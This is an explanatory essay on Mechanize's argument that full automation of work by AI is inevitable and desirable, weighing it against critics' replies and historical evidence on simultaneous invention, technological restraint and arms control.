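# Mechanize's essay "The future of AI is already written" and the replies to it

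## What the essay claims and who wrote it

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the San Francisco startup Mechanize, published the essay *The future of AI is already written* on October 6, 2025. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies humanity will develop. They think AI that replaces human workers is one of these technologies, and that the only real choice left is whether to hasten it or wait for someone else to develop it.

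The essay defends a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely shapes society, whatever people intend. A person can accept one of these two claims without the other. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil mostly argue that technology develops by its own logic. Some of their critics agree that technology shapes society and see that as a reason to worry about AI.

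### Mechanize and the Google deal

All three founders came from Epoch AI, a research institute co-founded by Besiroglu that measures the capabilities of AI models. They launched the company on April 17, 2025. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said its purpose was to enable "the full automation of the economy", meaning that machines would do virtually all paid work. They estimated the market at about $18 trillion a year in the United States, the total that American workers earn, and around $60 trillion worldwide. They were betting that most of the value of AI would come from ordinary labor rather than from "geniuses in a data center". The AI models of the time were too unreliable for that and too prone to lose track of long plans.

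Mechanize's remedy was better training material, so it builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. An RL environment is a simulated, automatically graded task that a lab uses to train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success. Cristian Dina explains in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) that each coding environment consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. The model might have to find a bug or add a feature. The grader's score serves as the reward, and over many attempts training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Mechanize began with software because code is well suited to automatic grading. It doesn't train models itself, so any contribution it makes to full automation comes through the labs that buy its environments.

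In early August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion for a deal with Mechanize, which then had about 35 employees. The startup had raised $9.1 million earlier that year at a valuation of $500 million. According to Dina, Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive license to the technology, without buying the company. SiliconANGLE, in *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), noted that Google had made similar deals with the startups Windsurf and Character, and that this structure avoids the antitrust scrutiny of a full acquisition.

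Google had completed the deal by September 12, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying a later Business Insider report. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed a move to Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly went too. Guive Assadi is now chief executive of what remains of Mechanize, which expects to continue with other business. Sina says the company lost its founding team but names only Besiroglu among the founders who moved. The only price it gives is the $1.5 billion figure from the talks.

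### The four claims

The essay opens with a choice Mechanize faced between building agents that take over entire jobs and building tools for augmentation, meaning AI that helps people do their jobs without replacing them. Barnett and colleagues say this is a false choice because somebody will build the agents anyway. They defend that answer with four claims, each of which is a section heading.

The essay first argues that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged." In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart of which inventions a player needs before others become available. Applied to history, it means the order in which technologies become possible, each depending on earlier ones. For example, nobody could have built a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. That much is uncontroversial, but the founders also claim that once the prerequisites exist, the invention follows quickly,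 and different people arrive at much the same thing. They cite simultaneous inventions, such as the aluminum smelting method that two men found separately in 1886, and resemblances between societies that developed without contact, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish. From these they infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

If they are right about that, an inventor who declines to build something changes very little, since another inventor will soon turn up. But a government that bans a technology, or a group of governments acting together, is in a different position. Hall and Héroult both wanted to smelt aluminum, and no one was trying to stop them. The evidence for the first claim therefore leaves organized refusal largely untested, and the essay has to address it to support the second claim, "We do not control our technological trajectory".

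The founders address two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams supply energy at a similar price. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence. They think a fair test requires a technology with no good substitute, and they choose nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them. They conclude that people can delay or regulate such a technology but cannot forgo it.

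The third claim, "Full automation is inevitable", applies this rule to AI. A machine could in principle perform any task, so AI could raise productivity almost everywhere, and a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. This alone would not show that AI must replace workers, since a country could adopt AI that assists them. The founders answer with an example about cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once without human help. They conclude that augmentation will do well while AI remains weak, then lose to full replacement because the human has become the bottleneck.

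Barnett and colleagues grant that people can hold a technology back for a time, so someone who accepted all their claims so far could still want full automation to come as late as possible. They therefore need their last claim, "Full automation is desirable". They foresee enormous material wealth, medical cures that lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain, and judge that the benefits will likely far exceed the costs. They make this case in two paragraphs, then invite software engineers to apply for a job.

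The third claim could be true even if the first is false, because profit and military power might force full automation on the world even if most inventions were historical accidents. But it does depend on the rule about overwhelming advantages. The fourth claim is independent of the others, because a person can want full automation without thinking it inevitable, or think it inevitable and dread it.

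### The captain, the stream and the hedges

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream rushing down into a valley along the path of least resistance. In this comparison, bans and crash programs are barriers that slow the stream but don't stop it from reaching the valley floor. They contrast this with the more common image of humanity as a ship's captain who charts a course, avoids storms and selects the destination.

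The image of the stream doesn't fully support the thesis it is meant to illustrate. A barrier across a stream can change the water's route as well as its speed, and two routes to the same valley floor can cross very different terrain. But the founders expect the route to be much the same too, with "roughly the same technologies" appearing "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever people now choose.

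The founders use "roughly" three times in one sentence, just after writing "to a first approximation", but they don't say how far history could depart from the pattern before they would count it as a departure. A fifty-year delay might refute their claim, or it might count as only a temporary obstacle. By the end of the essay they have dropped the hedges and call the march toward full automation "inexorable".

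The thesis also narrows in scope. It first covers technology in general, but by the end of the second claim it covers only technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt them. Judging by how the founders handle nuclear power and cloning, the thesis applies only if a technology brings its benefits quickly and has no substitute that works about as well for about as little money. People can apparently steer technologies that fail either condition, which include a large share of all technologies.

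The narrower thesis is much easier to defend, and it is enough for the argument about AI. But the argument then depends heavily on the room-cleaning example. The nearest substitute for AI that replaces workers is AI that assists them. If assistive AI could stay competitive, full automation would be more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons, and by the founders' own rule, people could choose to restrict it.

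### The replies

Luke Drago noticed this narrowing and wrote a section-by-section rebuttal, *Technocalvinism*, which the Cosmos Institute published on October 28, 2025. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a startup that works on AI aligned to individual users. *Technocalvinism* takes its title from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Ordinary technological determinism treats technology as a central driver of history, but a technocalvinist, as Drago uses the term, treats it as the only driver and concludes that nobody is to blame for speeding up a harmful technology.

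Others responded on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the founders deny human agency altogether, including the possibility that humanity will get better at acting as a whole. Ilija Lichkovski argued that a few people and moments have outsized effects on history, so technological paths diverge over time. A colleague of Lichkovski's who posts as senyakk replied to both sides in *Human Agency at Stake*. Senyakk accepted that automation is inevitable but argued that the real loss of control comes from unequal ownership of the machines.

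The remaining reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, is by a Substack writer who goes by Keller and is also a determinist. Keller believes that how a society produces things largely predicts what it is like. For example, rice needs shared irrigation, so rice farmers have to coordinate more than wheat farmers do. That belief is why Keller is alarmed, since governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labor may have little reason to treat them well. Keller responds to the image of the stream by pointing out that a lot of the world's water is not at the bottom of the ocean. Some of it stays in lakes and glaciers, miles above sea level, for a very long time.

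### Four things that might be fixed

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate four questions about a technology: whether it arrives, whether it comes before or after other technologies, when it arrives, and what form it takes and who benefits. Evidence that settles one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

The founders' case is strongest on whether a technology will arrive, at least for technologies that meet their two conditions, and senyakk agrees with them on this. The order in which technologies arrive is less clear. Lenses had to come before telescopes, but many technologies don't depend on each other in this way. Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers should come before tools for defending them. When neither technology is a prerequisite for the other, their order isn't fixed by the tech tree and depends on what people decide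 to work on.

Barnett and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 as an invention that came soon after it became possible. Judging by the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train such a model existed only from around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But they also grant that bans cause delays, and they founded a company to make full automation come sooner, so they cannot regard the date of full automation as fixed. Google's reported offer works out at more than $40 million per Mechanize employee. Part of that was for a license, but the offer suggests that Google thought these particular people could affect how fast its models improved.

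In the essay, the founders say least about what form automation will take and who will benefit. "In roughly the same way" is a claim about form, but they do not explain there how people without wages would get a share of the new wealth. For senyakk, the open questions are where people deploy automation, how fast, and who gains from it. Keller makes a similar point using the example of the British Empire. Britain was too small to hold its colonies forever, and in that sense their independence was inevitable. Canada and Australia gained theirs through a slow, orderly transfer of power, while in India independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

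## Evidence from the history of invention

Since at least the 1920s, scholars have collected evidence on whether different inventors end up with the same technologies. This evidence supports the founders' view that important technologies will arrive, but gives much less support to their view of the order and form in which they do.

### Simultaneous invention

Hall, in the United States, and Héroult, in France, both made aluminum by dissolving aluminum oxide in a molten mineral and running an electric current through it. Ten years earlier, in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day, a few hours apart. If all four worked independently, the invention would hardly have been delayed without any one of them. Independence is a safer assumption for aluminum than for the telephone. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew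 Existed*, one of Bell's biographers thinks Gray got the idea from rumors about Bell's plans.

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases of simultaneous discovery in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also noticed that scholars had repeatedly and independently come up with the idea of simultaneous discovery since the early 19th century.

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. Their compilers looked for simultaneous inventions and did not count those that only one person made. They also had no way to include inventions that were possible but that nobody made.

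Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to fix the first problem in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each one for rivals. He counted anyone who built a version that worked or nearly worked, seriously tried to build one, or only described a mechanism that might have worked. For example, he counted Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, although nobody could have built a working one with the materials of the time. He tried to leave out copyists such as Thomas Hancock, who began working on vulcanized rubber after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

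Of the 190 inventions, 105 involved more than one effort, and in 72 cases more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. The rate did not change much between 1800 and 1970, and it was similar for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions. Many of these classifications were judgment calls, but the pattern is too strong for a few mistakes to overturn it.

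Clancy found far lower rates for ordinary research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein found a similar rate, 2.9%, among biologists who work out protein structures. These biologists deposit almost every finished model in a shared database before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same protein. The rate for patents was lower still. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of successful applications.

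Clancy used the figures for science to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If there is a 3% chance each year that somebody else will publish it, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54% (0.97^20). With a 2% annual chance, it is 67%. At these rates, most papers would have no replacement for decades. But if the annual chance is 10%, which Clancy tried as a figure for important ideas, only 12% of those ideas would still be unpublished after twenty years.

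Important ideas do seem to attract more rivals. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins that several teams had worked out received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. This pattern probably explains most of the gap between Clancy's rates and Potter's, since Potter looked only at famous inventions. Clancy concludes that the central discoveries in human knowledge don't depend on particular people, but the more minor ones do. Discoveries are most likely to be missed when nobody recognizes their importance beforehand, because few people are looking for them. AI that can replace workers is clearly not one of these, since several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. The founders are therefore probably right that one inventor's refusal would change little.

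### Societies that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been isolated from each other for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities with rectangular street grids, money, monumental stone buildings and officials who collected taxes. Mechanize's founders infer from this that a society's culture has little effect on its technology.

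The comparison is weaker than it looks because Spain had not invented most of these things by itself. The founders' list includes zero, for example, which Europeans learned from Arabic mathematicians, who had learned it from India. The comparison is therefore between two hemispheres, and the founders picked out the similarities. Lichkovski objects that they leave out the differences that mattered most in 1519, such as Spain's ocean-going ships and its greater capacity for organized violence. The Aztecs also had no iron tools. People in Eurasia had been smelting iron for more than two thousand years, so if both hemispheres were following the same tech tree, they were thousands of years apart on it.

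The founders list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations share, but Drago treats it as a counterexample. People in Mesoamerica, the region that includes Mexico and much of Central America, put wheels on children's toys but never built carts. They had roads, including one the Maya paved that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

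That reply is only partly convincing. Europeans had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in Europe in the Middle Ages, so the wheelbarrow was not an obvious step even for people who used wheels every day. If the missing animals do explain the missing carts, then physical constraints determined which technology people used, much as the founders would expect. But the best solution then differed between Mexico and Spain, which makes it harder to argue that a problem usually has only one best solution.

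The toys also illustrate a distinction in *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on the blog The Technium. Kelly says a technology can be inevitable in the trivial sense that somebody will eventually build it, or in the stronger sense that it will come into general use whatever people want. He thinks nearly everything that can be built is inevitable in the trivial sense. Mesoamericans built wheeled toys, but the wheel did not come into general use there. Mechanize's argument requires full automation to be inevitable in the stronger sense, while most evidence about simultaneous invention concerns the trivial one.

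Wars provide a better test than the Aztecs do, because the two sides start with the same knowledge and then lose contact. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which found that during the First World War the share of scientists' citations that went to enemy work fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles grew less alike every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields in which Americans did little work. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the country who might know the answer before a Soviet colleague helped him.

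So research can diverge quickly, at least in its details. But Clancy found no clear signs that the overall quality of mathematics changed dramatically when the Soviet Union collapsed and its results reached the West. Perhaps both sides had already found the most important results, or those results had crossed the border before the collapse.

The founders' last comparison is with biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. This suggests that physics allows only a few good ways to form a sharp image, and that these evolve repeatedly. Drago answers that spiders have eight eyes and that birds can fly while people can't, so there are many ways to stay competitive. The eyes in the founders' example also differ, since a vertebrate's nerve fibers run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot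 where they exit, while an octopus's run behind it and leave no blind spot.

Biologists disagree about how much weight such cases deserve. Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rerun with a tiny early change, completely different species would result. But Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, notes that human inventors, unlike evolution, can survey many possibilities before they build anything. Inventors may therefore converge more reliably than species do, which helps the founders' argument.

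### How long inventions wait

GPT-4 came two years after the computing power it needed. If that gap is typical, even the date of an invention isn't very flexible. But the founders measured from the last prerequisite to appear, which makes the wait look short. Drago argues that earlier decisions made the prerequisites arrive sooner. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with money from donors who expected no return. Drago thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Even if GPT-4 had followed its prerequisites at once, its date could have been very different if they had arrived earlier or later.

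Potter's study *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, looks at waiting times more broadly. Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 historic inventions first became plausible and when it would have been straightforward. Ninety percent appeared within fifty years of becoming straightforward, and 64% within fifty years of becoming plausible. All 60 of the inventions made after 1900 appeared within fifty years of becoming straightforward, and three-quarters of them within ten. Eight inventions took more than a thousand years to appear. The estimates are a language model's best guesses, as Potter acknowledges, and the list includes only inventions made by 1970.

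Some technologies have also disappeared after people invented them. Drago cites a Greek machine from the second century BC that tracked the movements of the heavens, and Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make for almost two thousand years. The concrete is the weaker counterexample, because modern engineers developed better building materials without the Roman recipe. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on Gwern.net, makes the general point that a technology needs only one of its possible routes to work. The Greek machine is harder to dismiss, because nobody built anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century.

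Lichkovski's main example is movable type. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it never transformed their society as it did Europe's, because they needed type for thousands of characters while Gutenberg needed only a few dozen letters. Senyakk draws the opposite lesson, arguing that people reinvented movable type because they needed it and that computers now handle Chinese characters as easily as Latin ones. In senyakk's view, only the length of the delay was an accident, not the convergence. The two writers are partly addressing different questions. Senyakk is right that printing eventually spread, but Europe had changed a great deal by then, and Lichkovski's argument is about those changes.

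Drago thinks this kind of defense makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because a determinist can answer any delay by saying that the invention came eventually. Drago adds that the founders judge an advantage by its results, so they can conclude that any technology people failed to develop was not decisive. Jason Crawford's *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, published by Roots of Progress, drew a similar complaint. It argues that we should count a delay only from the point when an invention is both technically possible and worth paying for. For instance, navies seem to have adopted flag signals late, but sailors needed telescopes to read them. A reader replied that anyone can explain away such a delay by finding another missing condition.

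The charge is fair to the essay as written, but the founders could answer it by setting a deadline. They could claim, for example, that major inventions arrive within fifty years of becoming straightforward. By Potter's estimates, that is true of nine in ten major inventions and of all those made since 1900. This would be a respectable theory that new evidence could refute, but it would allow delays long enough for a whole generation to spend its working life without the technology.

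In the largest example, Lichkovski traces the Scientific Revolution partly to the spread of Catholicism, which broke up kin networks in Europe and made room for institutions such as universities. Senyakk replies that other societies could have made the same advances by other means. We can't tell from history whether Senyakk is right, because there has been only one Scientific Revolution, and its results spread around the world before another society could have its own.

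*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* discusses a mathematical model by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman that gives senyakk some support. In the model, people occasionally combine the objects around them at random and keep whatever proves useful. Ten objects make 45 possible pairs, but a hundred make 4,950, so progress is slow for a very long time and then explosive. Under the model, an industrial revolution is inevitable somewhere at some time, with or without a profit motive, but not necessarily in Britain or in the eighteenth century. The model assumes that people remain free to tinker.

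### Order and path dependence

A contributor to the magazine Asterisk has built a real version of the tech tree, with more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections between them. The hourglass shows how loosely prerequisites can determine the order of inventions. It is simpler than a mechanical clock but came later, and no law of physics required that order. Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass by about 2,000 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built the first fully mechanical clocks.

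Kelly thinks technologies arrive in a broadly fixed sequence, in which people had to master fire before metalworking, metalworking before electricity, and electricity before global communications. But he thinks people can still choose the character of each technology. They could have built electrical systems around alternating current, which favors large central power stations, or direct current, which favors small local ones. He also thinks telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not.

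Early choices like these can last because of path dependence, meaning that they make some later outcomes much more likely than others. Clancy argues for this by noting that many inventions combine older ones, so the number of possible technologies is enormous. Researchers explore only a small and somewhat haphazard part of that space. A few of the designs they find get an early lead, often by luck, and then attract more users and more research, which extend the lead. The gasoline car is a familiar example. The roads, filling stations and suburbs built over the past century now favor technologies that work well with cars.

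Clancy also sees limits to this. Most possible combinations may be useless, which would leave inventors with far fewer real options than the total number of combinations. Inventors can also reach the same laws of nature by many different paths. Clancy concludes that major technologies will probably show up eventually, but that people can have a large effect on their timing, order and details. This supports the founders' view that such technologies will arrive, but contradicts their view of the order and form in which they do.

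Drago believes path dependence could also determine what kind of AI people end up with. While ordinary people still earn wages and can pay for AI that assists them at work, companies have the strongest reason to build it. If automation takes away enough of those wages, the market for assistive AI may shrink before the technology can compete. Drago therefore wants talented engineers to work on it now. However, a head start would not last if the founders are right that fully replacing workers is far more productive. Gasoline cars kept their lead partly because they were good enough to keep buyers, and assistive AI would have to be good enough too.

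## Evidence from attempts to control technology

Mechanize's founders count restraint as strong evidence only when people gave up something that would have paid off quickly and had no good substitute.

Nuclear power doesn't meet that standard, and the countries that turned against it seem to have lost fairly little by doing so. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the loss at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The money is a tiny fraction of a large country's income. The loss of life is much more serious, but nobody can tell which deaths a reactor would have prevented, so those deaths probably had little influence on voters.

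Lichkovski blames the decline of nuclear power mostly on culture, especially public fear after one Soviet accident. This is compatible with the founders' explanation, because voters could act on their fear without losing their electricity. Engineers had already invented the reactor, so the decline is evidence of how the form of energy supply was decided, but it provides very little evidence about whether people can stop a technology from arriving.

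### How competition works against restraint

The founders' rule needs a mechanism to explain why countries would adopt useful technologies. Drago, who admits that steering technology is hard, refers readers to the political scientist Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015), which proposes one called military–economic adaptationism. States and firms choose technologies for many reasons, but those that pass up a much better weapon or a much more productive machine become weaker than their rivals. Their rivals may then conquer them or take their customers, unless they foresee the danger and adopt the technology too. Eventually nearly all the remaining states and firms use it, even if they would all have preferred a world without it.

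Dafoe thinks people's values and quarrels can explain why one firm or country chose a particular design, while competition explains more about what whole societies do over long periods. This difference in scale would account for some of the disagreement between the founders, who write about civilizations, and critics who point to particular decisions.

States get most of their technology from abroad. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues that leaders become more willing to speed up adoption when they face more competition from other countries, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. If so, the pressure to adopt a technology varies with international politics and should be weakest where a society has few rivals or another country protects it.

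Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, includes the Tokugawa shoguns' 250-year ban on firearms in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of technological restraint. The ban lasted while Japan was largely isolated and had few rivals, and Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of the Amish, who do without many modern technologies but are protected because they live inside the United States and don't need their own army. Both examples fit Dafoe's mechanism. They also suggest that a society can abstain from a technology for a very long time if something shields it from competition.

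### Export bans and trade secrets

Barnett and colleagues give three more examples of failed control. Catholic monarchies in the 15th and 16th centuries licensed and censored printing, but Protestantism kept growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and new industries developed in Europe and the United States. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a back door for the authorities. Those efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

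These examples are about whether a government can control who uses an existing technology and what they do with it, because none of these governments was trying to do without the technology. Catholic kings had their own printers, and Britain wanted to keep its machines for itself. Even on the question of control, the record of censorship is mixed, since Spain and Portugal stayed Catholic.

A commenter on Kulveit's post responds with the example of silk. China kept a near-monopoly on silk production from about 100 BC until sometime between AD 200 and 600, even though merchants carried the cloth west along the Silk Road and foreigners had an enormous incentive to learn how to make it. Emperors seem to have imposed the death penalty on anyone who revealed the method or exported silkworms. The Byzantine Empire later guarded the same knowledge for centuries by limiting production to imperial factories.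 Its monopoly did not end completely until crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204.

The commenter grants that keeping a secret was very different then. Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that we may learn more from recent societies, which are more like ours, but that we can't exclude surprising cases just because they are premodern. The secrets also leaked at very different speeds. To make silk, a foreigner needed living silkworms as well as instructions. A skilled mechanic could carry the design of a machine abroad in memory, and anyone with an internet connection could copy encryption software for almost nothing. The harder a technology is to copy, the longer a government can probably keep it from others. In all these cases, control affected when other countries got the technology and who profited from it in the meantime.

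### Nuclear weapons

The founders chose nuclear weapons as their fair test, and the development of those weapons supports their view. Several countries built the bomb despite its dangers, and none of the major powers that have it has given it up. Later events support the founders less. Another commenter on Kulveit's post points out that there are fewer nuclear weapons than at the Cold War peak, and that nobody has used one since the Second World War. The total has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000. That is still enough to destroy any country, so the reduction shows that countries can control the size of their arsenals, but not that they are willing to live without them.

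Most countries, however, live without nuclear weapons. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, and says states abandoned most of them. The founders could reply that many of these states had a substitute, because a powerful ally had promised to defend them. This is a plausible explanation for West Germany or South Korea. But if an alliance counts as a substitute, then governments can sometimes create substitutes through diplomacy. Looking at what a technology does would then not be enough to tell whether people can refuse it.

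The superpowers also did not build some weapons that they had considered. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material for contaminating an area. These examples are weaker evidence, because a country with ordinary hydrogen bombs would have gained little from either weapon.

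Lichkovski's examples concern the use of weapons that already existed. In 1983 Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. Either man might have started a nuclear war by deciding differently, so individuals can still have very important choices to make even when a technology is inevitable.

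### How often people hold back

A few striking cases don't show how common restraint is, and two projects have tried to collect more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected a large gain from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. The group has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine challenge trials in detail.

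Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and says that opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the necessary experiments. But the benefits would come slowly and the whole world would share them, so a country that refuses to experiment doesn't fall behind its rivals. This restraint is therefore consistent with the founders' rule.

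Challenge trials are harder for Mechanize to explain. In these trials, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can produce an answer sooner than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that not using them for COVID-19 vaccines cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. It attributes this to the incentives of the boards that approve medical research. A board can expect blame if a volunteer dies, but little credit for the people a faster vaccine would save. The first company to finish would presumably have made a great deal of money, yet the companies ran ordinary trials. Those trials were a substitute of sorts, because they still produced vaccines within a year, several months later than challenge trials might have.

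Maas's preliminary list is much larger, with about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further investigation. It includes some long delays that nobody intended. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733. These delays are evidence that timing can vary widely, but not that people can deliberately refuse a technology.

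The two collections can show that restraint happens, even when the stakes are high, but not how often it fails. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier writing, and then picked promising ones to study. Clancy found the same weakness in the old lists of simultaneous inventions.

Maas thinks the usual bias is the opposite, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones that nobody built. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Sometimes they are right, and Maas acknowledges that many programs ended because of cost, doubts about whether the technology would work, or political infighting. Maas sees real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. Some of Maas's explanations are also debatable. Maas says electric cars lost their early share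 of the American market because drivers saw gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but gasoline also stored far more energy than the batteries of the time.

Maas was not optimistic about applying this history to AI. Technologies had been easier to abandon when they needed long, uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. Maas judged in 2022 that AI mostly lacked these features. The lack of profitable intermediate products describes AI especially poorly now, since companies sell each new model while they develop the next.

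### Building the alternative first

Another way to influence technology is to speed up a preferred alternative. This approach, called differential technological development, means deliberately advancing some technologies relative to others, such as defenses before weapons. It doesn't require anyone to give up a technology for good. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, proposes a US policy to accelerate both beneficial and defensive technologies, because AI won't automatically solve the most important problems first.

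Drago's main example is renewable energy. For a long time there was no good substitute for fossil fuels, and a strict reading of the founders' rule would have implied that the world was stuck with them. Governments and investors supported solar power while it was still too expensive to compete. As manufacturers made more panels, they learned to make them more cheaply, until solar could compete on price. Drago says renewables now provide close to half of all electricity, but the worldwide share was about a third in 2024, although renewables made up nearly half of generating capacity.

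Even with the lower figure, this is probably the best case against the founders. They treat whether a technology has a substitute as a fact about that technology, but here people created the substitute because they disliked the technology they had. The founders could answer that cheap solar power was always on the tech tree and would have come eventually. That may be true, but public money seems to have brought it forward, and the timing matters a great deal for the climate. The example suggests that people can influence the order and timing of inventions and the form of the energy supply, but it doesn't show that they can create a competitive substitute whenever they want one.

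The Apollo program is a purer case of political will, since no company would have paid to put people on the moon in 1969. The essay on Mechanize's website doesn't discuss it, but Drago attributes to the company the view that Apollo doesn't count because it was useless. Drago replies that both superpowers saw great strategic value in the space race, which also created early markets for integrated circuits and renewable energy. Drago also thinks Apollo brought some technologies forward by decades.

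Apollo gives some support to both sides. The American government clearly changed when people reached the moon. But astronauts stopped going in 1972 and didn't land again for more than fifty years, as Mechanize's founders would expect of a technology without a large economic or military payoff. Apollo suggests that a government can make a technology arrive sooner by spending heavily, but that the technology may not stay in use unless somebody has a reason to keep paying for it. Solar power did better because it eventually became cheap enough to sell.

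### Whether humanity can learn to coordinate

The historical cases all come from a world of competing states, and Kulveit objects that the founders assume this can't change. Humanity isn't very good at acting as a whole, but Kulveit thinks it is getting better. Kulveit also thinks a civilization able to act intentionally could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. Kulveit describes a race between people who build technology for coordination and people who are trying to make human labor worthless.

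One commenter calls the supposed trend wishful thinking and says that even if it is real, such a change would take 100 to 500 years, while the problem with AI will come in 10 to 50. The commenter also asks who is building this coordination technology and how it is supposed to work, which Kulveit's post doesn't explain.

This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes that a new kind of civilization will arrive in time, but governments don't need to transform civilization to restrict a single technology. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, about 13 years after scientists first warned about them. Industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, so that agreement was easier to reach than one on AI would be. A similar effort on AI could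 still succeed within the commenter's 50 years, but might well come too late if there are only 10.

### The value of a delay

The founders treat the possibility of delay as a minor exception, but several critics think it is the most important part of the argument. A commenter on Kulveit's post compares it to stopping a car going 60 miles an hour. The car will stop whether the driver brakes gently or hits a wall, but the difference matters a great deal to the passengers.

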